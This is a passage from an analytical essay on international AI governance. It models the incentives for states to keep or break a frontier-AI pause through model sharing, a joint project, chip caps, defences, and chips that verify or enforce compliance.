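Governments can't take back knowledge once they have shared it. In the simple version of Gan's catch-up formula, a leader that shared enough to halve a six-month lead would shorten its response window from 12 months to 8.2. In the full model, halving the diffusion of knowledge lengthens the window from 12 months to 14.9. A leader that wants time to respond therefore has a reason to keep its knowledge secret, while a follower that fears domination has a reason to demand that the leader share it.

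Sharing the use of a model instead of its weights could ease this conflict. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could let other states run a leading model privately, without letting them copy it or remove its safeguards. The leader could charge a market price but couldn't withdraw the model afterwards. The followers would have better AI for defence without learning how to train it. This would lower T and shorten breakout time less than open research does. Aarne and Petrie warn that forcing a leader to share through its chips would be technically difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model.

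#### A joint project

The parties could also move all frontier development into one international project. None of them would then have a national frontier programme with which to break out of the agreement, and all would share the best system. Aarne and Petrie call this a significant political demand, but think it could develop from earlier arrangements for sharing models or for letting states veto each other's training runs.

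A joint project changes which breach is most tempting. A member could use what its staff had learned to start a rival project, or it could try to take control of the shared one. Taking control could be worse than an ordinary breakout, because the violator would start with the best AI in the world and the others might have nothing comparable. A joint project therefore reduces T only if no member can take it over. The parties would still need to check that nobody was developing frontier AI elsewhere.

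#### Fewer chips

Aarne and Petrie say that a cap on the total stock of chips would require tracking the supply chain but no special hardware. A freeze would also stop the response window from shrinking.

The right size for the stock depends on which kind of breach the parties fear more. The table assumes 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents and uses Gan's square-root rule for research speed.

| Declared stock, in H100-equivalents | Hidden chips as a share of it | Relative speed of an open dash |
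|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 25% | 0.1 |
| 200 million | 0.25% | 1 |
| 3.2 billion | 0.016% | 4 |

A larger declared stock of chips makes a hidden project less important but speeds up an open dash. Parties should therefore prefer a small stock if they trust their searches for hidden chips, and can accept a large one if they trust their ability to stop a dash.

A commenter on the plan preferred to restrict compute tightly and let algorithms improve slowly, and thought that this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but gave no calculation. The AI Futures Project considers this version one of about five that compete with its own, and *Plan A* concedes in its list of further research that it would be easier to enforce. A world with fewer chips would also have less AI for medicine, science and defence, so C might fall along with T.

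#### Defences

Better defences can lower T without making anyone give up AI. A violator gains less from advanced hacking tools if its rivals have secured their power grids and weapons, and less from a new pathogen if they can detect it and make vaccines quickly. Defences also raise S, because they reduce the harm to a party that complies while another cheats.

Suppose C is 3 and R is 1. If T is 5 and S is −5, a party does better by breaking the agreement, however much it trusts its rival. If defences reduced T to 2.5 and raised S to 0, the party would comply once it was 67% confident that its rival would too. Most of the other measures raise S by much less.

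But some defences would frighten a rival. Aarne and Petrie say that highly advanced missile defence would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. They suggest that states could promise not to develop such technologies, though verifying that promise in the long run might mean monitoring a country's whole research system. Hardening civilian networks and making vaccines are safer because neither helps a state escape retaliation. Defences also take time to build, and nobody can prepare for an attack that only a more advanced AI could invent.

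### Rules that watch and rules that bind

AI chips could either verify compliance, by reporting what they were doing, or enforce it, by refusing forbidden work.

Verification alone lets the other parties abandon the limits as soon as they detect a breach, but it also leaves what Aarne and Petrie call a "compute overhang". Every party has a large stock of unrestricted chips and can turn to forbidden research immediately if the agreement fails, which makes the resulting race faster and more dangerous. In their model, the extra danger also discourages a breach, so the agreement may be less likely to fail, but its failure would do more harm.

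Enforcement blocks ordinary cheating. A state that wanted to leave openly would have to start making unrestricted chips, which would take time and warn the others. The delay would slow the shift in power. In Powell's example, a peaceful bargain was possible when the shift took four years but not when it took one. Enforcement would also let a state that is falling behind rely on its promised say over the rules for as long as the enforcement held. Under verification alone, the leader could withdraw that say once it was strong enough.

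The danger is that one party secretly defeats the lock while its rivals' chips stay restricted. This could make a breach worthwhile under Aarne and Petrie's condition. Suppose complying is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. A breach is then worth 0.74 if quick detection keeps the violator's chance of winning at 55%, but 1.08 if defeating the lock raises that chance to 80%.

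A strong lock makes that success less likely, but a failed attempt must also leave the violator worse off than not trying. Suppose the others discover a failed attempt and reduce the violator's payoff to 0.7. Trying is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 79%. If failure would leave the violator no worse off, even a small chance of success makes trying worthwhile.

Aarne and Petrie's preference for verification alone assumes that a violator couldn't do decisive damage in the few hours before the others responded. That assumption would become less safe during a long pause if compute kept growing, because a violator would need less time each year to do such damage.

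#### Who can change the rules?

Enforced rules would need regular updates as AI changed. In one of Aarne and Petrie's designs, every major state must sign each new version, and a version expires after perhaps three months. If the states can't agree on a new version, a smaller group can extend the old one. Without such extensions, one state could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign, which would be especially dangerous if it had already freed its own chips from the rules. Instead of stopping, the chips could fall back on a basic set of rules that allowed ordinary uses but no frontier research.

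The parties could also combine the two approaches by having chips block only the most dangerous training and report on everything else. This would leave less unrestricted compute available for a race and fewer rules for a violator to escape.

The parties might agree in advance on a way to unlock everyone's chips after a confirmed breach, which would reduce the advantage of defeating the lock. But the accused state can't have a veto over the unlocking. If only two blocs hold the keys, excluding the accused lets the accuser unlock its own chips whenever it chooses, so the agreement no longer binds anyone. Other countries that both sides trust would need to judge the evidence before the violator's lead became permanent.
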